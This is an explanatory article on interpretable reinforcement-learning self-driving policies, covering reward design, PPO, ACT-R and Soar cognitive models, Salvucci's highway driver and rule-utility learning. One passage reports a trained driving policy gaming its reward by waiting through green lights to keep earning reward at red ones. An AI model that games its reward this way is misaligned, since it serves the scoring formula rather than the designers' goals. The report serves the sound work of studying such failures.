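# Interpretable reinforcement-learning drivers: cognitive models, reasoning paths and safety validation

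## What a learned driving policy is and why it is hard to read

A self-driving car's policy is the function that turns the situation on the road into an action, such as braking or steering left. Engineers can write the policy by hand or train it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program drives and receives a number, called the reward, that scores its driving. The training procedure then changes the policy to increase the reward. Most policies trained this way are neural networks, which output an action without explaining why they chose it.

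One line of research instead builds the policy from a cognitive model, which is a computational account of how a person perceives, remembers and decides in a task. The driver's decisions are written as IF-THEN rules, and reinforcement learning tunes which of the competing rules the policy applies. Because the rules stay readable, an engineer can look up which conditions matched and which rules fired before the car braked. This ordered record is called the reasoning path.

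A single traffic situation will serve as the example throughout. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NL2CA*, staged it in a driving simulator. A car is in the leftmost of three lanes, behind a slow vehicle. If it pulls out to overtake, a second car in the rightmost lane starts to move left, and both head for the same piece of road in the middle. Suppose the driver of the first car has two rules:

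- Rule A: IF there is a slow vehicle ahead and the middle lane is clear, THEN change lane.
- Rule C: IF there is a slow vehicle ahead, THEN stay and follow.

The two central questions are whether people can read the reasons behind a learned driving policy's actions and whether those reasons help show that the car is safe. Readable reasons are not enough to establish safety, because a rule can be easy to understand and still steer the car into a collision.

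### State, action and reward

The state is the information the policy receives about the situation. In the example, it might include the car's own speed and lane, the gap to the slow vehicle, and the position and speed of the car on the right. The action is the policy's output. In *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), this is three numbers at each time step, for steering, throttle and brake. In other designs, the policy chooses among whole manoeuvres, such as "follow" or "change lane". Many policies give a probability for each action, so a policy might brake with probability 0.3 in a given state.

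The reward is where the designer's wishes enter, and it is cruder than one might expect. Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this sum:

reward = 200 × collision + speed + 10 × speeding + off-lane − 5 × (steering angle)² + 0.2 × lateral − 0.1

The collision, speeding and off-lane terms are each −1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Speed is in metres per second, and anything above 8 counts as speeding. The lateral term penalises hard cornering, and the constant at the end means that standing still lowers the total reward.

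In the example, this sum gives a car 2.9 points per step for following the slow vehicle at 3 m/s. In the middle lane at 7 m/s, the car would get 6.9. Overtaking therefore adds 4 points per step, while a collision subtracts 200, as much as fifty steps of that gain. The sum scores outcomes and has no term for what the car on the right is about to do or why waiting would be sensible.

Training aims to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The total is the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead consequences matter. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a driver with γ = 0.7 that holds each action for one second during training, which gives a planning horizon of about 3.3 seconds. With those settings, a collision five seconds after the car pulls out counts about 0.17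 times as much as an immediate one.

A reward can also produce bad behaviour that is hard to predict from its formula. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an earlier driver that is rewarded at each moment for travelling at the desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps collecting reward. Lights in their simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some training runs produced a policy that stayed still through the green light and waited for the next red. This behaviour eventually disappeared in most runs, but the final policy still approached green lights unusually slowly.

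The replacement reward is the share of the route that the car completes in each step. Minor infractions such as speeding multiply that reward by a factor below 1, and a collision ends the episode. The car can complete at most 100% of the route, and it gets no reward for waiting at lights.

### How training changes the network

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the method that many of these drivers use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered about 100 papers and found that over 80% relied on model-free methods such as PPO. Model-free methods learn from what happened on the road, without building a separate model of how traffic responds.

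A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and the multipliers are its weights. PPO changes these weights in rounds. The current policy drives for a fixed number of steps, often in many simulators at once, and the program stores every state, action and reward. The program also keeps a separate estimate of how much reward each state usually leads to. It compares what followed each action with this estimate to calculate the action's advantage, which *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains as how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average action in that state. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. After several passes over the data, it collects fresh data with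 the new policy.

What PPO adds is a brake on the size of each change. Let the ratio be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average, over all stored steps, of

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and ε is a small number, typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy braked behind the slow vehicle with probability 0.30, and braking turned out well. Raising the probability improves the objective up to 0.36, and any rise beyond that gains nothing more from this sample. Had braking turned out badly, the gain would stop at 0.24. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way: if braking was good and its probability falls, the loss counts in full.

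The clip removes the gain from a large change, but large changes can still happen because other samples move the same weights. Clipping still helped a lot when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, they got 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or other penalty.

### Why the weights give no reason

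An advantage is calculated for an action in a whole state. When braking turned out well, the update strengthened braking in the presence of everything the state contained: the gap, the other car's position, the lane and the car's own speed, without identifying which of these mattered. Over training, the weights accumulate an enormous number of these small corrections. *DriveMLP* reports 100 million simulation steps of training, with about 2,000 updates in each round, and Jaeger and colleagues used 300 million samples.

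Even small networks are hard to interpret. Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units each for their robot tasks. There are 4,096 weights between those two layers alone, and no single weight stands for "slow vehicle ahead". Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) say in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that it is intractable to track and explain each parameter and then scale that up to the whole network, so experts cannot tell why the policy chose a specific action.

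Suppose the trained network brakes in the lane-change example. It may be responding to the shrinking gap to the slow vehicle, to the car on the right, or to something that merely coincided with danger during training, such as a stretch of road where many crashes happened. All of these produce the same pressure on the brake. The engineer has every weight and can recompute every intermediate value, but the arithmetic is not divided into steps that a person would accept as reasons. Jaeger and colleagues could explain the waiting at green lights, but their explanation came from the reward and the timing of the lights.

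### Between perception and control

A policy is usually one part of a larger system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the system into perception (what is around the car), localization (where the car is), planning (where it should go and how it should behave towards others) and control (moving the wheel and pedals to carry out the plan). The decision to change lane or follow is part of planning.

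Learned policies vary in how much of this they take over. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared both ends of the range. Their modular driver used one network to label the road, lane markings and moving objects in the camera image. A hand-written planner then switched between five states, such as "road-following" and "hazard-stop", and a simple feedback controller steered and braked. If the car stopped, anyone could check which state the planner was in. Their reinforcement-learning driver used a single deep network to turn sensor readings into commands, so it had no such named state to check.

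The rule-based drivers of Deng and colleagues take precisely annotated scene elements as input instead of camera images, and output steering, throttle and brake signals. The neural driver of Jaeger and colleagues also starts from a correct description of the scene, in the form of a labelled map from above. The reasoning path is therefore limited evidence of safety, because it can look correct when perception has failed. If perception misses the car in the middle lane, for example, the condition of rule A matches and the rule fires, with no sign of the error in the reasoning path.

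Correct input of this kind comes from a simulator, so far mostly CARLA in this line of work. CARLA runs as a server that simulates streets, vehicles, pedestrians, weather and vehicle physics. The driving program connects to it, sends commands and receives sensor readings. The first version had two small towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and cameras as its only real sensors. Delavari and colleagues report that CARLA now also has lidar (a laser scanner), radar, satellite positioning and a recorder that replays a drive. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses version 0.9.15 with six town maps, and Jaeger and colleagues used the same version.

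For reinforcement learning, CARLA's realistic images matter less than the data it reports: the exact position and outline of every moving object, the state of the traffic lights, the force of any collision, and how far the car has strayed into an oncoming lane or onto a pavement. The data on objects and traffic lights can go into the learner's state, and the data on collisions and straying can go into its reward. A researcher can script the car on the right to move left whenever the learner pulls out, let the two collide, reset the scene and try again thousands of times. Exact positions are not available on a real road, but Jaeger and colleagues note that a perception system could realistically supply their inputs, at lower accuracy.

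### Three things that go by the name of interpretability

The field uses "explainable" and "interpretable" loosely. Atakishiyev and colleagues say in a footnote that they will use the two interchangeably, and many paper titles include one or the other. The terms cover pictures of what the vehicle perceives, post hoc explanations and policies that are readable in themselves, each of which helps with a different question.

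The driving system built by Chen and colleagues is a clear example of using a picture to explain a policy. It is now mainly of historical interest, but few papers have been so frank about what such a picture leaves out. The system compresses recent camera and lidar images into a compact set of numbers, called the latent state. One network turns the latent state into an action, and another turns it into a small overhead map of the road, the planned route, the car itself and the surrounding vehicles. The simulator supplied the true maps for comparison during training, but in use the map is produced from the latent state alone.

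The maps were accurate on average, with a mean difference from the truth of 0.032 per pixel value over 10,000 frames, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a dangerous error can have little effect on this average. A missing car that covers 30 of the map's 4,096 pixels would add less than 0.01. The maps were more useful for examining individual crashes. In one collision at an intersection, the other vehicle was missing from the map. In another, the map showed a vehicle entirely in its own lane when it was partly in the car's lane.

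So the map can expose a failure of perception but not what went wrong in a decision, because separate networks produce the map and the action from the latent state. If the map shows the car on the right and the policy pulls out anyway, nobody can tell from the map whether that car influenced the choice. Chen and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the framework "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions".

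A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for the decision, given the finished policy, a particular input and the resulting action. The best-known form is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. In the example, it might highlight the back of the slow vehicle. This is a hint about where to look, and Chen and colleagues thought this sort of information "rather weak". The map also doesn't establish whether the highlighted part caused the action, which is the problem of faithfulness.

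When a policy is readable in itself, a person reads the same object that chooses the action. Qing and colleagues include decision trees and logic rules in this category, and stress that this property is fixed when the designer builds the policy. Rules A and C are a small policy of this kind, and even they need a close reading. When there is a slow vehicle ahead and the middle lane is clear, both rules match, and their wording doesn't settle which one applies. In the drivers built on cognitive models, the choice depends on a learned number attached to each rule. Neither rule has a condition about the car in the right lane. An engineer can find that gap by reading the rules, but would have to find it by testing if the policy were a neural network.

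## How cognitive models represent a driver's deliberation

Rules A and C don't specify how the driver found out that the middle lane is clear, how long it takes to act on that, or which rule applies when both match. A cognitive model has to specify these details, and most of them come from the cognitive architecture in which the model is written.

A cognitive model covers one task, such as highway driving. Researchers build it on a cognitive architecture, a general framework that they reuse across tasks and that provides the memories, the timing and the procedure for choosing a rule. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes an architecture as task-independent infrastructure. According to the Soar manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge about how to act.

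Soar and ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought-Rational) are the two oldest and most widely used architectures. ACT-R's developers mainly wanted to model human behaviour and Soar's wanted to build general AI agents, though researchers have used each for both purposes.

### One cycle of ACT-R

ACT-R has two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts in small units called chunks. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) gives the speed limit on a typical US highway as an example. Each chunk has an activation, a number that rises with use and decays over time, and a chunk whose activation falls too low cannot be retrieved. Procedural memory holds production rules, which are IF-THEN rules such as A and C.

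The model represents the current situation in a small, fixed set of buffers, each holding a single chunk. One buffer holds the goal, another holds what the eyes have just picked out, and another holds the most recently recalled fact. Rules can test only the contents of the buffers, so a fact in declarative memory has no effect on the driver until a retrieval copies it into a buffer.

Suppose a cycle starts with the slow vehicle in the visual buffer and the memory of a recent glance at an empty middle lane in the retrieval buffer.

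1. ACT-R compares the IF part of every rule with the buffers.
2. The matching rules form the conflict set, here A and C. A rule about red lights stays out of it.
3. ACT-R picks one rule from the set. According to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, the choice depends on how well each rule matches and on its utility, a learned number. If rule A has a utility of 6.2 and rule C one of 5.7, rule A is the likelier choice.
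4. The chosen rule fires. Its THEN part changes a buffer, for instance by setting the goal to "change lane", or sends a command to the eyes, the hands or declarative memory.
5. The buffers now hold something different, and the next cycle starts from there.

In models of human behaviour, choosing and applying a rule takes about 50 milliseconds. The eyes and hands can work while rules fire, but only one rule fires at a time.

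ACT-R learns the utilities from rewards. When a reward arrives, it updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward, using a record of when each rule fired. A smooth overtake therefore raises the utility of rule A, and a near miss lowers it. Cognitive reinforcement learning uses this kind of update to train a driving policy.

According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), utility separates whether a rule applies from how desirable it is. This matters for interpreting the driver's reasons, because a person can check a rule's IF part against the road, whereas a utility such as 6.2 summarises past outcomes without their circumstances. Even the modelled driver has no access to this number, because rules cannot test utilities. An engineer can print it, but it explains about as much as a weight in a neural network does.

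ACT-R can also learn new rules. When two rules fire in succession, a process called production compilation merges them into one and removes any memory retrieval between them. A learner might see a highway sign, recall that the limit is 65 mph, and compare the speedometer with it. With practice, a single rule compares the speed with 65. The merged rule starts with a low utility and takes over only after ACT-R has learned it many times. From then on, the record of fired rules is shorter and no longer includes recalling the limit as a step.

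### Soar and the unsolved choice

In Soar, by contrast, the unit of action is the operator, which may be external, such as changing lane, or internal, such as recalling a fact. Separate rules propose operators, evaluate them and apply the chosen one. All matching rules fire in parallel, while the operators compete for selection.

In the example, one rule would propose changing lane because the vehicle ahead is slow and the middle lane is clear, and another would propose following. If the middle lane filled up before the choice, the first proposal would lapse because its conditions no longer held. Evaluation rules then add preferences, which can rank one operator above another, mark an operator as best or worst, reject it, or give its expected reward as a number. A fixed procedure uses these preferences to select an operator, and application rules send the command to the wheel.

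Soar differs most from ACT-R in how it handles an impasse, which occurs when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences don't decide between several operators, or when the program lacks the knowledge to apply the operator it has chosen. At an impasse, Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace in which it uses the same machinery to try to resolve the impasse. Soar picks between operators at random only where the preferences allow it.

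If changing lane and following were tied, the program could try out the lane change on an internal copy of the road. It might predict that the car on the right will move left and that the two cars will collide, and so return the preference "following is better than changing lane". It can do this only if someone has given it the knowledge that cars in the far lane sometimes move over.

Soar then turns the solution into a rule, a process called chunking. The rule combines the result with the conditions it depended on: IF there is a slow vehicle ahead, the middle lane is clear and there is a car in the right lane, THEN prefer following. In similar situations, this rule supplies the preference at once and, as *Flexibly Instructable Agents* explains, the impasse doesn't recur. Soar can learn a rule from one solved impasse, whereas ACT-R needs many repetitions. That speed is useful in an AI agent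 but less convincing as a model of human learning. Laird, who helped create Soar, says researchers had to modify it to require repeated learning when they wanted to match people closely.

Soar's preferences are more useful to a reader of the record than ACT-R's utilities. An ACT-R record can show that rule A had a higher utility than rule C, 6.2 against 5.7, while a Soar record can include the conditions under which following is preferred to changing lane, which an engineer can dispute. But Soar also allows numeric preferences learned from reward, and a driver trained to rely on those loses most of this advantage.

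### Salvucci's highway driver

*Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (Salvucci, 2006) describes the best-documented attempt to model a whole driver in one of these architectures. The model, written in ACT-R, represents an experienced driver in a midsize car on a multilane highway. It has three parts, for control, monitoring and decision making, which take turns because only one rule can fire at a time.

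**Control** covers steering and speed. The modelled driver looks at two points. The near point lies in the centre of the lane, 10 metres ahead. The far point is the vanishing point of a straight road, the inside edge of a coming curve, or the vehicle in front. The steering angle φ then changes by

Δφ = k_far Δθ_far + k_near Δθ_near + k_I min(θ_near, θ_nmax) Δt

Here θ_near and θ_far are the visual angles of the two points, Δ marks the change since the last pass, and Δt is the time since then. The first two terms counter any sideways drift of the points, and the third pulls the car towards the centre of the lane. Salvucci set the weights k_far, k_near and k_I to 16, 4 and 3. To change lane, the driver switches to the near and far points of the new lane. This makes θ_near jump, so the model caps its effect at θ_nmax, 0.07 radians (about 4 degrees).

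Speed follows a similar equation:

Δψ = k_car Δthw_car + k_follow (thw_car − thw_follow) Δt

A positive ψ presses the accelerator and a negative ψ presses the brake, and a magnitude of 1 means the pedal is fully pressed. The time headway thw_car is the number of seconds the car would take, at its present speed, to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. The desired headway thw_follow is 1 second, and the weights k_car and k_follow are 3 and 1. If the headway has shrunk from 1.22 to 1.20 seconds in the last 0.15 seconds, the first term is 3 × (−0.02) = −0.06 and the second is 1 × 0.2 × 0.15 = +0.03, so ψ falls by 0.03 and the driver eases off slightly.

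One pass through both equations requires three rule firings, which take at least 150 milliseconds. The first rule directs attention to the near point, the second records its position and shifts attention to the far point, and the third updates the wheel and pedals.

**Monitoring** is how the driver keeps track of other vehicles. When the car is steady in its lane, the driver has a 20% chance on each pass of checking the left or right lane, either ahead or in the mirror. If the driver finds a vehicle there, the model stores it in declarative memory with its lane and distance. Because the memory's activation decays, the model can forget a car that stays in the blind spot. Salvucci notes that nobody had yet tested this prediction.

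**Decision making** concerns lane changes. In the right lane, the driver wants to pass once the headway to the vehicle in front drops below 2 seconds. In the left lane, the driver moves back when there is no vehicle in front. Before any change, the driver tries to recall a vehicle in the target lane and then looks ahead and behind. The driver cancels the manoeuvre after recalling or seeing a vehicle within 40 metres. The rules have names such as "recalled-in-safe-zone" and "decide-no", so a list of the rules that fired is almost a plain-English explanation.

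The lane-change example shows a gap in these rules. Salvucci's driver passes on the left, so the scene must be mirrored, with the slow vehicle in the right lane and the second car in the far left one. The driver checks the middle lane, finds it empty and pulls out. Like rules A and C, these rules don't check the lane beyond it. The lane change ends only when the car reaches the centre of its new lane. If the second car ends up directly in front, the speed equation will reduce ψ, but by then both cars are in the same lane.

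### What the comparison with human drivers tested

The human data came from 11 people who drove a simulated highway for a total of 311 minutes. Salvucci, Boer and Liu had used these data to check a 2001 prototype in *Toward an Integrated Model of Driver Behavior in Cognitive Architecture*. The 2006 model drove the same highway for 50 minutes, and Salvucci compared its averages with those of the human drivers. The figures below are R² values, where 1 means perfect agreement.

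| | Lane keeping and curves | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Position in lane | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Where the driver looked | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Some of this agreement arose because Salvucci adjusted the steering weights and the cap until the model's behaviour fitted measures like these. Other results are more impressive because he had not designed them. Like human drivers, the model drifted towards the inside of a curve, because it steers to keep the inside edge steady in view. It also rarely looked straight at the near point, as is true of human drivers.

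To compare lane changes by people and the model, Salvucci divided each one into ten equal units of time before averaging, so the R² values don't reflect differences in duration. A unit lasted 0.51 seconds for the people and 0.64 seconds for the model, which means the model took about a quarter longer to change lane.

The larger problem for a report on reasoning is that each lane change in the comparison starts when the person or the model announces an intention to change lane. The figures therefore measure how a driver carries out a decision already made. They don't test whether people decide to pass at a headway of 2 seconds or give up because of a car 40 metres away, and Salvucci chose both numbers informally. The abstract of the 2001 paper claims success in predicting aspects of decision making, but the numbers in the table support the steering equation far better than they support the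 overtaking rules.

Later researchers have built on the approach. *CogDriver* is an ACT-R driver that makes errors, learns, and can keep driving in simulation for long periods. Eiras and colleagues used Salvucci's driver to represent the human when they verified an assistance system.

### Cognitive models without driving rules

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) classifies cognitive models as theory-informed methods that complement the much larger group of methods that learn driving from data. Many of these cognitive models contain no IF-THEN rules for driving.

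Evidence accumulation models represent a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. In *Human Decision-Making in High-Risk Driving Scenarios*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) put 58 drivers in a simulator behind a car travelling at 80 km/h. When the gap closed to 40 metres, the car in front braked hard, at 8 m/s², while another car travelled in the left lane. Each driver had to brake or steer left.

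In the model, a single number moves up or down as evidence comes in, with random noise added at every moment. Each response has a threshold, and the first one the number crosses determines what the driver does and when. The number's average rate of change, called the drift rate, depends on the driver's initial speed and the gaps to both vehicles. The starting point can favour one response, which represents a prior bias.

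Such a model predicts choices and reaction times together, which Salvucci's fixed thresholds are not meant to do. Its record consists of a few inputs and a number that fluctuates over time. A reader can work out that a short gap to the car on the left pushed the number towards braking, but won't find a reasoning step such as "the left lane is occupied, so steering is out".

In active inference models, the driver compares predicted futures. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who holds beliefs about the surrounding vehicles, generates candidate plans, and predicts the outcome of each. The model scores a plan by its expected free energy, which is lower when the predicted outcomes are closer to what the driver wants and when the plan would resolve more uncertainty. The driver adopts the plan with the lowest score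 and keeps to it until accumulated surprise passes a threshold. This delay gives the model realistic reaction times.

In one simulation, an oncoming car begins to cross into the driver's lane at 0.8 seconds. The modelled driver expects others to obey traffic norms and loses that trust only gradually. The driver switches to braking and swerving at 3.4 seconds, and changes plan again at 4.6 seconds, when the first swerve proves insufficient. In the lane-change example, the same trust would probably make the driver pull out and then have to reconsider.

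The record here contains the beliefs, the predicted paths, the estimated chance of a collision and the score of each plan. An engineer can therefore check what the driver expected to happen under the plans it rejected, which Salvucci's rules don't allow. But someone still has to interpret the numerical preferences and probabilities behind the scores.

Dual-process accounts divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, effortful one. For driving, they predict quick, unreflective responses to routine situations and slower responses to unfamiliar conflicts. This prediction is looser than the others and hard to link to a mechanism. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an attempt to map the two systems onto Soar, which ended with the conclusion that the categories are hard to map onto specific computational processes without further analysis. A driver model based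 on a dual-process account leaves a readable record only if its slow system is built from rules, plans or something similar, and its fast system may leave none.

### The driver who brakes before thinking

Experienced drivers often brake before they can say why. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by separating simple decisions from complex ones. Simple decisions, such as those in car-following, go straight from perception to action, while complex ones require the driver to weigh alternatives such as yielding and passing.

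In Salvucci's model, braking behind a slowing vehicle is a simple decision. The pedal moves because the headway term in the speed equation turns negative, and the overtaking rules play no part. The rules in the control loop take about 150 milliseconds, and moving the foot from accelerator to brake takes another 700. The record would show three rule names and a change in ψ. It would give the cause of the braking correctly but contain no alternative that the driver considered.

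The architectures can also place deliberation earlier, during learning. A learner may have reasoned that brake lights ahead mean a shrinking gap and that a shrinking gap calls for braking. Compilation in ACT-R, or chunking in Soar, would turn this reasoning into one rule that fires in 50 milliseconds. The rule keeps the conditions for braking but not the reasoning steps, which the driver worked through months or years earlier.

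Some of the confusion comes from the word "deliberate". Laird describes even a single 50-millisecond selection as a unit of "deliberate action", and by that standard all driving is deliberate. In the ordinary sense of the word, sudden braking involves hardly any deliberation, though it is a decision with a trigger and a reaction time. An evidence accumulation model describes it at least as well as a set of rules does. Rules are better suited to the choice between overtaking and following, where the driver has time to recall, look and change their mind. Drivers explaining a sudden stop may describe deliberation that never took place, so the reliability of their accounts matters to anyone who builds rules from them.

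### Thoughts or notation

Researchers have long disputed whether people think in production rules, and there is serious evidence that they do. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, note that many psychological experiments have investigated the theory behind ACT-R. ACT-R's developers also link its parts to brain regions. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* pairs the goal buffer with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the matching and firing of rules with a loop through the striatum and thalamus.

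For driving, the best argument that rules are more than notation comes from timing. Salvucci reports that an earlier version of his model, combined with a model of dialling a phone, successfully predicted how dialling disturbs steering. The disturbance arises because rules fire one at a time and the two tasks have to share that single stream.

But a stream that handles one thing at a time need not consist of rules, and several facts favour the more modest view. Salvucci and a colleague had already shown that the steering equation reproduces human steering on its own, outside ACT-R, so the good steering results provide little evidence about the rules around it. ACT-R also represents as one rule a decision that Soar divides into several, and Laird concedes that there is no consensus on which is right. Even a fixed list of rules doesn't determine what the modelled person does, because the ACT-R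 literature contains several rival methods for choosing among the rules that apply, which Gall and Frühwirth implemented.

The names used in a cognitive model's rules don't affect its behavior. According to the Soar manual, the architecture works the same whether a program calls its blocks "blocks" or "chandeliers". Similarly, a driver model would behave identically if someone renamed "middle lane clear" to "X17". The programmer's choice of label makes the rule readable, but the rule is accurate only if the test behind the label detects a clear lane.

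An engineer looking for the fault in an automated driver doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the rules determine what the program does regardless of how people think. The psychological claim matters when someone argues that, because a car runs on a model of a person, it will hesitate, yield or misjudge a gap as a person would. There is good evidence that Salvucci's driver resembles people in how it steers and where it looks, but much less evidence that it resembles them in when it decides to pull out.

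## How reinforcement learning changes which rule is applied

Salvucci set the thresholds of his highway driver model by hand, and they did not change as it drove. Cognitive reinforcement learning also starts from prewritten rules, but rewards then change how often the car pulls out under rule A and how often it stays behind the slow vehicle under rule C.

### What the developers claimed

A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed this approach to driving over several papers. *Cognitive Reinforcement Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Hou and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework in which a cognitive model turns the state into "cognitive signals" and uses them to simulate how a person would decide. The outcome of the decision then supplies the reward.

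They tested the framework in CARLA. They claim in the abstract that it is interpretable and "performs equally well as the conventional reinforcement learning methods". Matching a strong neural driver while remaining interpretable would be valuable, but the abstract gives no figures and doesn't identify the conventional methods, so the comparison could equally have been with a weak one.

Two papers followed in 2024. Qi, Hou and Ye published *Cognitive Reinforcement Learning: An Interpretable Decision-Making for Virtual Driver*, and Li, Qi and colleagues published *Interpretable Autonomous Driving Model Based on Cognitive Reinforcement Learning*. Both titles present interpretability, rather than better driving, as the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. A virtual driver, as *Counterfactual Evolutionary Reasoning for Virtual Driver Reinforcement Learning in Safe Driving* (2023) uses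 the term, is a program that advises a human driver and can also drive the car itself.

Deng and colleagues later used the driver model of Li, Qi and colleagues as a baseline, describing it as one that experts designed by hand. When they trained it on recordings of human drivers, its choices came hardly any closer to people's in two of three traffic scenes, including the lane change. They conclude that the model depends more on its designers' judgement than on what it learns.

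Reinforcement learning can affect a choice only when the conflict set contains at least two rules that lead to different actions. If the experts write conditions so exact that only one rule matches in each situation, the program picks that rule whatever its utility is.

### The three equations

Deng and colleagues print the learning procedure as three short equations. The first gives the probability that the program picks rule i from the conflict set:

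P(i) = exp(u_i / σ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / σ)

Here u_i is the utility of rule i, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any utility into a positive number. The sum in the denominator runs over every rule j in the conflict set, so the probabilities add to 1. The number σ sets how random the choice is. If σ is very small, the program nearly always picks the rule with the highest utility, and if σ is very large, it picks among the matching rules almost evenly.

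The formula depends only on differences between utilities, so adding 5 to all of them would not change the result. Deng and colleagues set σ to √2 (about 1.41), so each additional point of utility roughly doubles the odds that a rule is applied instead of its rival.

The second equation sets the share of the reward that a rule receives:

r_i = R − βΔt

R is the reward, which is 10 when the driver's action agrees with what a person did in the same situation and 0 when it doesn't. Δt is the time in seconds between rule i firing and the reward arriving, and β is the amount by which each second of delay reduces the reward. Delay reduces the reward because a rule that fired just before it probably had more to do with it than a rule that fired long before.

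With β at 0.01, this correction is tiny. A rule that fired half a second before a reward of 10 receives 9.995, and one that fired ten seconds before receives 9.9. Rules that fire on the way to a rewarded action therefore all get nearly the same credit, even those that had no effect on the action. The neural driver in *DriveMLP* discounts delayed rewards much more steeply.

The third equation changes the utility:

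u_i ← u_i + α(r_i − u_i)

The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old utility. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the utility moves from its old value towards the latest reward. The utility is therefore a running average of a rule's rewards, with recent rewards counting for more.

This is easier to follow than PPO because only the utilities of the rules that fired change, and an engineer can check the arithmetic with a calculator. The drawback is that a utility averages a rule's rewards over every state in which it fired, whereas PPO compares an action's outcome with what is usual for that particular state.

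### Two rewards for staying behind the slow vehicle

Suppose rules A and C both start with a utility of 0, and α is 0.2, an illustrative value. A slow vehicle is ahead and the middle lane is clear, so both rules match. Their utilities are equal, so the program picks each with probability 0.50.

It happens to pick rule C, and the car stays in its lane. The person in the recording did the same, so a reward of 10 arrives half a second later. The rule's share is 10 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 9.995, and its utility becomes 0 + 0.2 × (9.995 − 0), or about 2.0. The next time both rules match, the probability of following is

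exp(2.0 / 1.41) / (exp(2.0 / 1.41) + exp(0)) = 4.1 / 5.1 ≈ 0.80

A second reward raises the utility by a fifth of the remaining distance to 9.995, to about 3.6, and raises the probability to 0.93. Later steps are smaller, as the table shows for a rule C that always agrees with the person and a rule A whose utility stays at 0.

| Rewards so far | Utility of rule C | Probability of following |
|---|---|---|
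| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.998 |

After two rewards, the driver chooses to follow (rule C) with a probability of 0.93, but a driver behind a slow vehicle has to make this choice repeatedly. If it chooses once a second for ten seconds, the chance that it picks rule C every time is only 0.47, so the car pulls out in more than half of such encounters. A driver that follows can still decide to overtake a second later, but one that pulls out may be unable to return.

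### What a utility of 6.2 means

If a rule agrees with people in a share p of the cases where it fires, its rewards average about 10p, and its utility settles around that number. In a driver trained this way, the utilities of 6.2 and 5.7 in the ACT-R example would mean that rule A had agreed with people about 62% of the time and rule C about 57%. With this half-point gap, the first equation gives a 59% chance of picking rule A.

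A gap this small means little, because the utilities keep changing when α is 0.2. Each new reward determines a fifth of a rule's utility, and the last ten together determine almost 90%. For a rule that agrees with people about 60% of the time, the utility would typically be about 1.6 points above or below its average, so the order of rules A and C could easily change from one day of training to the next. A smaller α would make the utilities fluctuate less but slow learning.

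The trained driver also doesn't make each choice as often as people do. If 70% of people follow in this scene and 30% pull out, rule C settles around 7 and rule A around 3. The difference of 4 points gives a following probability of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for people. A larger σ of about 4.7 would restore the 70/30 split, but a scene where people split 90/10 would need a σ of about 3.6, so no single setting can reproduce both. This matters if the driver is meant to simulate human traffic, because engineers may want to test against the minority who pull out.

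### The conditions stay as someone wrote them

Reinforcement learning changes the rules' utilities but not their content. It can't add a condition to rule A or create a new rule, so the driver can't make a distinction that is missing from the rules' IF parts.

Neither rule A nor rule C includes a condition about the right lane. Suppose that in half of the training scenes a car there is about to move over and people follow, while in the other half the right lane is empty and people overtake. Both rules match in every scene, so each is right in half of the scenes where it fires. Both utilities settle around 5, and the driver pulls out half the time whether or not there is a car on the right. More training scenes wouldn't help. A neural network that receives the right-lane car's position as input could learn this distinction, but nobody could then read it off the weights.

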